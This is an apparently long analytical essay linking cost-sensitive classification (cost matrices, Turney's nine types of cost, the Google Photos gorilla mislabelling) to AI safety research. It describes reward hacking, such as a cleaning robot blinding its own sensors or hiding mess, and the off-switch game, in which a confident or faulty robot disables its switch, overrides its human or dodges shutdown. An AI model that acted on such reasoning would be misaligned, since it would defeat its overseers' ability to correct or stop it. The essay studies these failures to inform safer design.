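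Russell recommends that designers admit they don't know the true costs and build algorithms that take this uncertainty into account. He and his colleagues had also worked out this idea mathematically. The algorithm might occasionally ask a Google designer whether it is worse to mistake a dog for a cat or a person for an animal. If the costs remained very uncertain, it might leave some images unlabeled.

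Setting the costs probably takes less work than the count suggests, though. Russell says only that the costs are "potentially distinct", and his sample question is about people and animals in general. If 300 of the labels are animals, a designer can fill 300 cells at once by deciding that any animal label on a person costs 1,000. This rule would have covered "gorilla" even if nobody at Google had thought of the word. But it wouldn't cover a label that insults people without naming an animal, so someone would still have to think of the right groups.

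Russell ends the example with reports from early 2018 that Google Photos would not classify even a very clear picture of a gorilla with two babies. This resembles a much cruder version of the abstention he recommends. His kind of algorithm could decline to label a photo that might show a person and still label obvious gorillas. Google removed the label for every photo, which is equivalent to deleting a row of the matrix. When WIRED uploaded 20 photos of chimps and gorillas, some turned up under "forest", "jungle" or "zoo", and the rest were hard to find.

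Google spokesman Michael Marconi defended the block to The New York Times, saying that the benefit of labelling monkeys and apes "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Margaret Mitchell, a co-founder of Google's Ethical AI group who worked with the Photos team after the incident, likewise weighed how often anyone needs to label a gorilla against the harm of perpetuating stereotypes. She supported removing the label "at least for a while".

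The size of the service strengthens their case. If an app makes this mistake once in every ten million photos of people, it will still make 100 such mistakes in labeling a billion.

### The standard model

Russell's point about unequal errors also appears in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, his textbook with Peter Norvig, which introduces loss functions with the example of a spam filter. Losing a real message is worse than letting junk through, so a filter that makes more errors can be the better one. Suppose that, out of a thousand messages, one filter lets through 10 pieces of junk and another throws away 5 real messages. If each piece of junk counts as a loss of 1 and each real message thrown away as a loss of 10, the first filter's total loss is 10 and the second's is 50.

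*Human Compatible* extends this reasoning from two labels to thousands. Its notes to the passage cite news reports about the incident but no research on cost-sensitive learning, although Elkan had set out the same decision rule in 2001. Russell seems to have arrived at the cost matrix through general decision theory, which both fields share.

Russell's conclusion goes further than Elkan's. He uses the Google Photos incident as an example of a fault in what he calls the standard model of AI, in which designers build machines to optimize a fixed, known objective. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, sums up the model as "we define the objectives and the machine does the rest". It covers a route planner that minimizes the cost of a journey, a reinforcement-learning agent that maximizes reward, and a statistician who minimizes expected loss, as a classifier with a cost matrix does.

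In Russell's view, better numbers would have helped Google but not fixed the underlying fault, which was treating any set of numbers as final. He sees very little chance that people can specify their objectives completely and correctly outside artificial settings such as a Go board. The more capable the machine, the more damage it can do by pursuing a flawed objective.

The photo incident supports only part of this argument. It suggests that a large company can overlook an important cost, but the mistake was easy to stop once someone noticed it. Alciné could see the label and complain, and Google could switch it off. Russell accepts that designers have usually fixed the major errors in an objective by trial and error. The incident provides little evidence about his worry that machines of increasing intelligence and global impact "will not allow us that luxury".

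Russell gives another example in *Human Compatible* that is closer to the danger he has in mind. He argues that social-media algorithms designed to maximize clicks learn to change users' preferences, because it is easier to find things that more predictable users will click on. These algorithms change the people whose clicks they predict, whereas a wrong label doesn't change who is in a photo.

### Costs, data or labels

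Russell infers that Google used equal costs, but he doesn't document this, and he acknowledges that it is unclear exactly how the error occurred. The inference is reasonable because equal costs are the default, but they may not have been the main cause of the error.

Two former Google employees who had worked on the technology told The New York Times that the training collection contained too few photos of Black people and that Google had not asked enough employees to test the feature before its release. *Deep Learning and Ethics* (2023) distinguishes two sources of bias: a problem specification that fails to capture the designer's goals, and data that are unrepresentative or incomplete. Its example of the second is PULSE, a program that turns low-resolution faces into sharp ones. PULSE's developers had trained it on a database of mostly white celebrities, and when someone gave it a low-resolution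 portrait of Barack Obama, it produced a white man's face.

Unequal costs and better data can be used together, and Zunger's two fixes roughly correspond to them. How much a better cost matrix would have helped in 2015 depends on the probabilities the network produced. If it gave a photo of Alciné's friend a 40% chance of showing a person, the costs in the example above would have kept the label off. At 0.01%, the app would have posted the label anyway, because the expected-cost rule relies on the network's probabilities.

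Russell doesn't report these probabilities, and the 80 photos aren't enough to infer them. The network may have been consistently and confidently wrong, but the app also applied labels to groups of similar pictures, so a single bad decision could have covered many of the photos.

In either case, a better matrix would have changed only what the app displayed, and the network would have been no better at telling the classes apart. A later episode suggests that this was a separate problem. According to a person familiar with the matter, Google's Nest home-security camera mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing, years after the Photos incident. The camera made this mistake even though Google knew by then how serious it was. The company fixed the problem before customers had access to the product.

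A shortage of training photos also complicates Russell's view that accuracy is a harmless objective for perception. Suppose that 2% of the people in a set of test photos are Black, and that a network misidentifies 10% of them but only 0.1% of everyone else. Its overall error rate is about 0.3%, so a designer who checks only the average has little reason to notice the problem. Provost and Fawcett's two rates similarly don't show who receives the false alarms. The designer could collect more photos of the people whom the network gets wrong, or give the existing ones more weight in training, although weighting can distort a model's probabilities.

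The harm also depended on the race of the person in the photo, which the labels leave out. Labelling a Black person a gorilla repeats a racist slur, while labelling a white person one is a silly mistake, but a matrix with a single column for "person" gives both errors the same cost. The donation researchers let costs vary from person to person. Doing the same here would require the app to estimate people's race, which many users would find objectionable. It is simpler to give everyone the worst-case cost, but someone has to know about the slur to do this, and a network can't learn its history from pictures labelled "person" and "gorilla".

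Even well-chosen costs may misstate the total harm, because the matrix gives each mistake a fixed cost and adds them up. The New York Times suggests that Alciné might have let a single mislabelled photo go, in which case 80 of them did far more than 80 times the damage of one. Mitchell, however, warns that one mistake can have "massive social ramifications". If she is right, the first public error may do most of the damage and later ones add less.

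Designers should remove some labels rather than set a cost for misapplying them. ImageNet, the image database that includes Russell's two terriers, also had categories for people such as "failure" and "loser". To set a cost for wrongly labelling someone a loser, a designer has to assume that the label is right for other people. A cost matrix can't show that a label should be removed, because it only lists costs for errors among the labels already chosen.

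"Gorilla" is the correct label for some photos, so removing it makes the product less useful, and this loss grows as the technology improves. When reporters showed a gorilla to Google Lens, a tool that searches the web with pictures, it returned photos of other gorillas but did not name the animal. Vicente Ordóñez, who studies computer vision at Rice University, speculated that Google and Apple might by 2023 have been able to tell primates from people but feared for their reputations if the feature failed again. If Google had given the error of labeling a person a gorilla a high but finite cost in the matrix, the label would come back once the network became reliable enough, but because Google deleted the label, it will come back only if someone at the company decides to restore it.

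## Costs missing from the matrix: Turney's list and the 2016 AI safety agenda

A complete cost matrix would have had a cell for the mistake whose cost Google overlooked, but some other costs don't fit in any cell. Peter Turney, a researcher at Canada's National Research Council, tried to list them in *Types of Cost in Inductive Concept Learning* (2000). *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which became one of the best-known papers in AI safety, set out five research problems about AI systems that do harm by accident. Some of these problems resemble items on Turney's list, though sometimes only in name.

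### Nine types of cost

Turney presented his list at Stanford on July 2, 2000, at a workshop on cost-sensitive learning. The invitation, *ICML-2000 Workshop on Cost-Sensitive Learning*, asked researchers what types of costs arise in practical applications. Turney's answer was that there are many, and that most research on machine learning ignored all of them. A few papers dealt with the cost of wrong labels, and very few with anything else. He counted money, time and a patient's quality of life as costs, and sorted them into nine types:

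| Type of cost | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Misclassification | Giving a case the wrong label |
| Tests | Measuring something about a case, such as taking a blood sample |
| Teacher | Asking an expert for the right label |
| Intervention | The effort of changing a process to get a different result |
| Unwanted achievements | Interventions that fail to produce the intended result |
| Computation | Running time, memory, and the size and complexity of the program |
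| Cases | Collecting examples to learn from |
| Human-computer interaction | Staff time spent preparing data, adjusting the software and interpreting what it learned |
| Instability | Getting a different model from a second batch of data about the same process |

Even the cost of a wrong label can vary from case to case, which a single number in a matrix cell cannot represent. A wrong diagnosis may do more harm to an elderly patient than to a young one. A factory alarm is useful only if it leaves time to respond, and a second alarm about the same fault is less useful than the first. Turney suggested that designers could sometimes keep a simple matrix by splitting the classes, for example into "sick-and-young" and "sick-and-elderly", but he called this an imperfect solution for costs that vary continuously.

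The cost of a test can include harm to the patient. Some people are allergic to the dyes used in X-rays, and an exercise stress test can cause heart failure in someone with heart disease.

The cost of the teacher is the cost of experts' time. A hospital may have plenty of scans, for example, but need a physician to label each one. Turney argued that a rational system would compare the expected cost of labeling a case itself with the cost of asking. In the earlier screening example, a false alarm costs 1 and a missed disease costs 9. Suppose a physician who is always right charges 0.5 per case. For the patient with a 5% risk, the system's best guess has an expected cost of 0.45, so it should decide alone. For the patient with a 15% risk, the best guess has an expected cost of 0.85, so the system should ask. Asking is worthwhile for any patient whose risk is between about 5.6% and 50%.

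Turney's example of intervention is an oil refinery. A program might learn from past data that the yield of one product rises when a certain sensor reads above some level. Operators can use this rule to predict the yield without changing the process. If the relationship is causal, they can also raise the yield by holding the reading above that level, and the cost of intervention is the effort this takes.

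Suppose the rule works 90% of the time. The other 10% of cases are "unwanted achievements", a term Turney took from another paper. Their cost depends on how much of the wrong product comes out, whether anyone will buy it, and how much it costs to refine or throw away. If this cost is constant, it fits in an ordinary cost matrix. But the matrix now describes an action that, unlike a diagnosis, changes the outcome.

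Turney concluded that misclassification cost has a "unique position" on the list, because nobody can judge most of the other costs without it. It is never rational to run a test if every test costs more than the worst possible mistake, but if mistakes are vastly more expensive than tests, it is rational to run every test that might help. Turney found it striking that earlier work on the cost of tests had largely missed this. The cost of unwanted achievements has the same role in judging interventions.

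An error in the matrix therefore affects the value the system assigns to further information, as well as its choice of label. For the patient with a 15% risk, a perfect test is worth up to 0.85 under the screening costs. If the designer had given both mistakes a cost of 1, the same test would seem to be worth at most 0.15, and the system would rarely pay for one or ask a physician.

Turney wrote of his list that "no doubt we have omitted important types of cost", and he hoped that other researchers would study the neglected ones. He also noted that designers are often unsure how large a cost is and could assign probabilities to a range of possible values, but he assumed that costs were known with certainty to keep the paper simple.

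### The robot and the vase

Amodei and colleagues define an accident as unintended and harmful behavior that comes from the poor design of an AI system. They illustrate their five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

1. Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
2. Reward hacking: the robot earns its reward for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
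3. Scalable oversight: the robot should throw away candy wrappers but keep a stray phone, and it can only occasionally ask people whether they have lost anything.
4. Safe exploration: while trying out ways to mop, the robot puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
5. Distributional shift (a difference between the conditions in training and in use): the robot learned to clean on a factory floor, and its harsh methods damage an office.

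Side effects and reward hacking come from a wrong objective. Oversight is a problem when the designer can recognize good behavior but checking it often is impractical. Unsafe exploration and distributional shift can occur even if the objective is right, because the robot has to learn by trial and error or from unsuitable data.

In a simpler version of the vase example, the robot has to move a box across a room and the vase is in the way. If the robot loses 1 point per second and going through the vase saves a second, it scores 1 point more than by going around, however valuable the vase is. Leaving the vase out of the reward has the same effect as treating it as worthless, even though the designer never decided that it was.

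A designer who thinks of the vase can subtract points for breaking it. But the robot might also short-circuit a socket or damage the walls, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone could identify and penalize every disruption. Adding entries to a cost matrix has the same limit, because each entry covers only a harm that somebody has thought of.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" therefore looks for ways to discourage damage without listing every kind. One idea is to penalize any change to the room. If change is measured from the room's starting state, the penalty would make the robot resist changes that other people make. It might be better to compare the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing is dangerous when the robot is holding a heavy box. The amount of change measured also depends on how the designer describes the room, because a spinning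 fan can count as constant or as always changing.

Another idea is to penalize the robot for having too much influence. For example, it shouldn't carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it doesn't intend to use the water there. One mathematical measure of influence is how much control an agent has over its surroundings. By this measure, a button that cuts off power to a million homes gives the agent only one bit of influence, because the button has just two settings. A robot penalized for influence might also destroy the vase to remove its option to break it later.

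A more modest proposal is to learn the penalty from many tasks, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. This resembles setting one high cost for labeling a photo of a person as any animal. Amodei and colleagues describe all of these ideas as preliminary and say that none would replace testing or careful thought about what could go wrong. They explained why a list of penalties falls short but had no working substitute.

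### Where the lists match

| Turney's list | The 2016 agenda | Resemblance |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted achievements | Side effects | Partial |
| Side effects of a test | Side effects, safe exploration | Close, for known dangers |
| Cost of the teacher | Scalable oversight | Close |
| Cost of instability | Distributional shift | Only in the name |
| No entry | Reward hacking | None |

Unwanted achievements and side effects both result from acting on the world, but an unwanted achievement is a failure at the task itself, as when the refinery makes the wrong product. A side effect can occur even when the task succeeds, as when the robot breaks the vase while delivering the box. The refinery would have a side effect of this kind if it made exactly the right product but polluted a river. Turney's disposal costs come close to covering this case, but they apply only to batches that went wrong.

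The allergic reaction is more like the vase example, because it harms the patient even if the diagnosis is correct. It is also unsafe exploration, since the doctor ordered the test to learn something. The main difference is that doctors already know about the allergy and can include it in the cost of the test, while Amodei and colleagues were concerned with dangers that nobody had listed in advance.

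The teacher and the overseer have much more in common, because in both cases good judgments are expensive and the system has to use them sparingly. Amodei and colleagues propose experiments in which an agent sees its reward only 10% of the time, or chooses when to ask for it, much as Turney's learner chooses which cases to show the physician. But Turney's teacher supplies the correct label, while the agent has to rely on cheaper signals when it can't see its reward, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot judged only on visible dirt could do well by hiding a mess under the rug.

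Instability in Turney's sense is different from distributional shift, although both sound like problems with changing data. A method is unstable if two batches of data from the same process lead to different models. Distributional shift is a change in the process itself, and it can make even a perfectly stable method fail.

### Why reward hacking is not on Turney's list

Two remarks in Turney's paper come close to reward hacking. He notes that if asking the teacher costs less than a correct answer, the learner will always ask, and if it costs more than a wrong answer, the learner will never ask. He was checking how a system would respond to a badly chosen cost. His remark about repeated alarms implies that if a designer gives a fixed reward for each correct alarm, a monitor can collect more reward by sounding the alarm again for the same fault. Similarly, Amodei and colleagues suggest that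 a robot rewarded for cleaning up messes might make new ones.

Changing an assigned cost would fix both of Turney's cases. The robot that switches off its vision is a harder problem, because the designer may have assigned the correct cost to a dirty office. The office stays as dirty as before, but the robot's score no longer registers the dirt. Turney's types are all real costs to somebody, such as a patient or a company, so his list has no obvious place for interference with how costs are measured.

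Amodei and colleagues give several reasons why such loopholes might be common. The robot can see only part of the office, so its reward depends on imperfect perception. A measure that usually correlates with success may stop doing so once the robot is rewarded for it. For example, a robot whose reward depends on how much bleach it uses might pour bleach down the drain. The reward must also be computed somewhere physical, such as a sensor, which a capable enough agent could tamper with.

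"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) considers the objection that a bad objective is one designer's mistake, to be corrected case by case. It answers that the same causes produce bad objectives in many systems, so research on those causes could help many designers. By contrast, a cost-sensitive researcher who discovered a missing cost would usually add it to the cost matrix.

### Who cited whom

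Amodei and colleagues reviewed earlier research on exploration and distributional shift at length. They wrote that "less prior work exists" for side effects, reward hacking and, to a lesser extent, oversight. None of their paper's 170 references is by Turney, Zadrozny or Margineantu. Elkan appears once, as a co-author of a survey on privacy.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" took some of the ideas it shares with cost-sensitive learning from other sources. To deal with distributional shift, it discusses giving more weight to the training examples that resemble the cases a system will meet in use, citing the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira. Zadrozny's weighting of rarely mailed catalogues uses the same principle. The paper also mentions assuming that the frequency of each class changes while its members look the same, which is the assumption behind Margineantu's rule for fraud. On learning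 when to ask people, it cites a paper on "active reward learning" and another that applies Bayesian decision theory.

*Taming the Monster* (2014), by Alekh Agarwal and colleagues, builds a method for learning from partial feedback on top of a program that solves cost-sensitive classification problems. Amodei and colleagues cite it among work on feedback loops, in connection with reward hacking, but don't discuss the costs.

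Later writers on AI safety often started from the 2016 agenda. The Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017) borrows heavily from it and lists well over a hundred research topics. Cost-sensitive learning is not one of them, though a field can contribute to a topic without being named in its heading. Wang and colleagues still cite the agenda in their 2026 survey of reward hacking. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) connects reward design to economics, where the principal-agent problem is how to design incentives for someone whose actions are hard to observe.

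There are exceptions. *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers* (2019) applies expected cost to safety-critical systems and studies attackers who alter an input to cause the most costly mistake rather than any mistake. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) cites both the 2000 workshop and the 2016 agenda, and explicitly aims to connect the two fields. Few people had probably made this connection before, since the paper could still present it as a contribution in 2025.

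The neglect was mutual. *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (2020) reports that people who build machine learning systems mostly ignored the alignment problem. One reason it gives is that the alignment literature conflated two types of problem. It also claims to prove that most algorithms in practical use don't suffer from the version of the problem it calls "strategic".

### Dietterich and Varshney

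Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University knew both subjects well. He organized the 2000 workshop with Turney, Provost and Margineantu, and supervised Margineantu's 2001 thesis on cost-sensitive methods. In 2015, the year before the agenda appeared, he and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research published *Rise of Concerns About AI* in Communications of the ACM. They compared one group of AI risks to the tale of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, and asked whether a self-driving car told to get to the airport as quickly as possible would drive at 300 mph and run over pedestrians.

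Dietterich (2017) used the airport example again in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, his presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He said that AI systems in high-stakes settings must be robust to "misspecified goals", and criticized optimization for assuming that its objective is correct. He also said that it is "impossible to enumerate all of the consequences of an action". This is the difficulty with the vase, and Dietterich traced it to the "ramification problem", which AI researchers had named long before. Amodei and colleagues also saw a connection to the frame problem, an old AI problem about how to specify what an action leaves unchanged.

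Most of Dietterich's safety research deals with what a system's model of the world leaves out. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich* describes a project to help classifiers behave safely when they encounter new classes, and to help agents notice unknown side effects by monitoring as many variables as possible. Dietterich (2024), in *AI in Open Worlds*, was still working on new categories and unknown kinds of failure. He had thus moved away from the cost matrix's assumptions that the label set is fixed and that the listed costs are complete.

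In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (January 2016), IBM researcher Kush Varshney drew on the meaning of safety in engineering and defined it as minimizing both the risk and the "epistemic uncertainty" of harmful outcomes. Risk has its usual meaning in decision theory, where the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and Varshney stressed it because harm often occurs in rare or unexpected conditions. He criticized standard training, which minimizes average loss on the available examples, for ignoring this uncertainty. Adding unequal costs to the average doesn't fix the problem.

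In *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016), Varshney and Homa Alemzadeh added that an unwanted outcome counts as a harm only if its cost exceeds some threshold. The expected-cost rule has no such threshold. If confusing two terriers costs 1 and labeling a person as a gorilla costs 1,000, that rule treats a thousand terrier errors as being as bad as one gorilla label. With a threshold of 100, only the gorilla label is a safety problem. Varshney therefore used costs to decide which outcomes count as safety problems, whereas Elkan had used them to choose a label. Neither Varshney nor Dietterich is a named author of any work on the agenda's reference list.

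### Possible reasons for the silence

Machine learning researchers had chances to come across cost-sensitive learning, though the two fields may have met at different conferences. The 2005 workshop on "utility-based data mining" (UBDM) took place at KDD, the home of the donation contest. But Turney's workshop was part of ICML, a leading general machine learning conference, and NIPS, another of these, hosted a workshop on cost-sensitive learning in 2008.

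The 2008 workshop's stated aim was to reduce the cost of acquiring data while keeping predictions accurate, and the 2005 workshop dealt with the economics of collecting data and of building and using a model. These are costs to the company that builds the system. Someone looking for research on harm to other people could reasonably have decided that the workshops covered a different subject.

Amodei and colleagues also focused mainly on agents, and say that some of their problems make sense only in reinforcement learning. They suggest that side effects and reward hacking had received little study because these problems matter most for complex agents in complex environments. This explains much of the gap, but cost-sensitive research was never limited to classifiers. Turney cites a 1991 paper by Ming Tan on "cost-sensitive reinforcement learning", and by 2002 Pednault and colleagues had treated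 charity mailings as a sequence of actions.

Amodei and colleagues may also have thought it unnecessary to cite anyone for the idea that some mistakes are worse than others, since standard textbooks, including Russell's, teach it. Their 2016 paper claimed only that *less* work existed on wrong objectives. Turney's paper does not contradict that, because it does not discuss how a system behaves when a cost is missing. His paper would have been more useful on oversight. Amodei and colleagues suggest that a system facing unfamiliar inputs could ask people for help, and Turney had already explained how to decide when asking is worthwhile.

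## Uncertain objectives: the off-switch game and learning costs by asking

Turney and Russell both raised the idea of treating costs as uncertain. This uncertainty matters when the machine can ask a question, wait for more information, or hand the decision to someone who knows more. If the machine can only choose a label, it makes the same choice as it would if each cost were fixed at its average.

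### What a question is worth

Suppose a sorting machine at a recycling plant decides which objects go into a crusher. Setting aside an object that isn't a battery costs 1 in staff time. Nobody at the plant knows whether a new type of battery catches fire when crushed. The manager estimates a 90% chance that it doesn't, in which case crushing one costs 1, and a 10% chance that it does, in which case crushing one costs 1,000.

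If qₖ is the probability that cost matrix Cₖ is the right one, the expected cost of predicting class i is

Σₖ qₖ × Σⱼ P(j | x) × Cₖ(i, j) = Σⱼ P(j | x) × [Σₖ qₖ × Cₖ(i, j)]

We can swap the sums as long as the doubt about the costs doesn't depend on the class of this particular object. The part in square brackets is the average cost matrix. Here the average cost of crushing a battery is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 100.9, so the machine should set aside anything with more than about a 1% chance of being a battery. It would make the same decisions if the manager were certain that the cost was 100.9. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes the equivalent result for agents as well known. An agent can replace a range of possible reward functions with their average, as long as it can't learn any more about them.

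Suppose the plant can phone the manufacturer to find out whether the batteries burn. Without the call, the best decision for an object with a 5% chance of being a battery is to set it aside, at an expected cost of 0.95. If the manufacturer says the batteries are safe, the machine can crush the object at an expected cost of 0.05. If they burn, it should still set the object aside. The average cost after the call is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.14, so the answer lowers the expected cost by 0.81.

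| Chance that the object is a battery | Lowest cost without asking | Average cost after asking | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.05 (crush) | 0.05 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.99 (set aside) | 0.11 | 0.88 |
| 5% | 0.95 (set aside) | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| 60% | 0.40 (set aside) | 0.40 | 0 |

The question has no value in the top and bottom rows because neither answer would change what the machine does. It has value only if the chance of a battery is between about 0.1% and 50%. One phone call about the batteries settles the cost for every later object, whereas Turney's physician gives an answer about one patient. For a thousand objects like the one in the 5% row, the call is worth 810.

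Abstention has this benefit only if it leads to better information. A side bin with a fixed cost of 0.5 per object is another row in the cost matrix, and the plant would use it for the same objects even if the 100.9 were certain. But if the worker who empties the bin knows about the batteries, sending an object there amounts to asking the worker.

These results depend on the manager's estimate of a 10% chance of fire. The possible fire contributes 100 of the 100.9, so if the manager had estimated a 1% chance, the threshold for setting an object aside would have been about 8% instead of 1%. If the manager had never thought of a fire, the phone call would have seemed worthless.

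### Training before the costs are known

Provost and Fawcett dealt with uncertain costs by keeping several detectors and choosing among them later. Komisarenko and Kull (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Classification with Cost Uncertainty*, ask how to train a single model for the same situation. The designer knows only a distribution of possible costs during training, but will know the actual costs when the model makes decisions.

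Their method averages the cost of a prediction over all the thresholds that might apply. Suppose that a false positive costs c and a false negative costs 1 − c, so that the decision threshold is also c. If the model gives a negative case a probability p of being positive, it will raise a false alarm whenever c turns out to be below p, and the alarm will cost c. If every value of c from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average cost is

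∫₀ᵖ c dc = p² / 2

By the same reasoning, a positive case has an average cost of (1 − p)² / 2. Apart from the factor of a half, this is squared error, one of the most common loss functions. Training a model on squared error therefore minimizes expected cost on the assumption that every threshold is equally likely. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for neural networks, gives much more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1. Komisarenko and Kull derive a family of such losses from the Beta distribution, whose two parameters set where the likely thresholds lie and how widely they spread.

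Komisarenko (2026), in *Aligning Training Loss to Evaluation Metrics in Deep Learning*, reports that training on the loss that matches the expected distribution of costs rarely gave the best results. The experiments compared 63 losses, each corresponding to a cost distribution, under 99 cost scenarios on six image-classification tasks. The loss for Beta(25, 25) performed best overall, ranking among the top ten in 53% of the comparisons. It concentrates on thresholds close to 0.5, which correspond to nearly equal costs for the two kinds of error, yet it did well in most scenarios except those with very unequal costs.

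It also had the best average rank for accuracy across nine datasets, although its advantage was statistically significant only over cross-entropy. All the tasks involved images, with classes that were balanced or only mildly unbalanced. Komisarenko adds that the method takes the cost distribution as given, but such distributions are often least certain in the tail, where the rare, high-cost errors are. The same difficulty applies to the recycling plant's 10%.

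### The off-switch game

A robot fetching coffee can't finish if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley, including Russell, studied whether uncertainty about the objective removes this reason. In their game, a robot has planned an action worth U to a human, and being off is worth 0. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off.

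The robot's aim is to maximize value for the human. Suppose that it estimates an 80% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 20% chance that it is worth −30:

| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −30 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | 10 | 0 | 8 |

A rational human lets the robot go ahead when U is positive and switches it off when U is negative. Waiting therefore yields U or 0, whichever is larger, and its expected value is E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never below U and never below 0,

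E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

and waiting is at least as good as either alternative. It is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to both good and bad outcomes. In the example, waiting gains 6 over acting at once, which is the 20% chance of a bad action multiplied by the 30 that the human's veto saves. This is the same calculation as for the phone call about the batteries, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to the standard result that free information never has a negative expected value.

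The gain exists because the human's decision depends on U. If lightning switched the robot off half the time regardless of the action's value, waiting would be worth only half of 2, and the robot would do better to protect itself. The gain also disappears if the robot is certain of U, because it then learns nothing from the human's decision. An ordinary agent with a fixed reward function has this certainty. It gains nothing by disabling the switch if the human is rational, but if there is any chance that the human will press it by mistake, disabling it is the better choice.

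Making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve this, because a robot that has no information about what people want can't pick a sensible action to propose. In the paper's simulations, the loss in value grows with the number of actions available to the robot. The game also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, find out the value of U for itself, and then decide whether to act.

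### The written reward as evidence

The robot in the off-switch game starts out uncertain about its objective, but designers normally give a robot a definite reward function. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to derive that uncertainty from the written reward. The robot treats the reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and interprets it in light of the environment the designer had in mind.

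In their example, an engineer named Alice writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target, preferably over dirt paths rather than grass. She expects no other terrain. The robot then encounters lava, which her reward function doesn't penalize. If the robot takes the reward function literally, it drives through the lava, just as the cleaning robot in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" knocks over the vase.

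The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a given reward if it leads to behavior that is truly good in the training environment. Write w for a possible true reward, w̃ for the reward that Alice wrote, and β for how good the robot takes her to be at designing rewards. The assumption is then

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β × average true reward, under w, of the behavior that w̃ produces in training)

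Bayes' rule inverts this to give the probability of each possible true reward. Because the training environment had no lava, a reward that penalizes lava heavily and one that ignores it would have led to the same behavior there. The zero that Alice effectively assigned to lava is therefore not evidence of what she wants, and the robot should remain as uncertain about lava as it was at the start. If the training environment had contained lava and she had still left out a penalty, that would have been evidence that she didn't mind it.

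A cost matrix could be read the same way. An entry of 1 for some error would be evidence only if the designer had tested the system on cases where that entry made a difference.

The robot then has to act on its uncertainty, and it faces the same problem as with the average matrix. Suppose that crossing a square of lava saves 2 points' worth of driving, and that the square might be worth −10, 0 or 10 with equal probability. The average is 0, so a robot that maximizes expected reward drives through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that averaging discards the uncertainty they had worked to get, so they have the robot plan for the worst case among rewards that fit the evidence. In this example, the worst case for crossing is 2 − 10 = −8, so the robot goes around.

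In tests on small maps with 5% lava, a robot using the method entered the lava substantially less often than the literal robot, even when the designer had provided no sensor reading that identified lava. All the methods did worse if the robot first had to classify each square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no label for lava and sometimes called it a target, another error caused by the fixed label set.

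A robot that plans for the worst case avoids everything unfamiliar, even a pot of gold. The method also requires the true reward, or something close to it, to be among the possibilities the robot considers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to using this kind of uncertainty well.

### Wrong priors and human mistakes

The guarantee in the off-switch game requires a human who makes the right decision. Suppose instead that the human makes the wrong one with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. In the earlier example, waiting is then worth

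0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 30 × e = 8 − 14e

which is better than acting at once as long as e is below about 43%. But if the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, the limit falls to about 3%. The more confident the robot is, the fewer mistakes it will tolerate before it overrides the human.

A confident robot is sometimes right to act without waiting for the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let its passenger switch it off. But acting without waiting is dangerous if the confidence is mistaken. If the true chance of a bad action is 20% and a human errs one time in ten, waiting is worth 6.6 and acting at once is worth 2. A robot that wrongly puts the chance at 1% will still act at once, because it calculates that this is better for the human.

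In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Ryan Carey turned this into the main objection to the approach. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general framework behind the off-switch game, a robot tries to maximize a reward that only the human knows. In Carey's example, a safe action earns 1, and a risky action is equally likely to earn 2 or −50, depending on a fact about the human's preferences. The robot has the right probabilities for this fact. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the robot computes the value of the risky action as 2 or 54.

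Both of those numbers are above 1, so a robot with the error takes the risky action whatever the human orders, just as the worthless phone calls in the battery example couldn't change the decision. In 5% of all cases, the robot has the error and the risky action loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. Nothing in the game yields more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the human does.

Giving the human a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot also computes that shutting down is worse. A hard-wired shutdown does help, because the human can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it does anything else, which gives an average of 0.9. But a faulty robot will take any route it can find that avoids the point where the shutdown works.

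Carey concludes that the theorem would protect people only if the robot were uncertain about everything that could matter, including bugs in its own design. He thinks exact reasoning over so many possibilities is intractable. An off switch is meant for when other safeguards have failed, so Carey wants a small shutdown module that is simple enough to verify and works even if the rest of the system is wrong.

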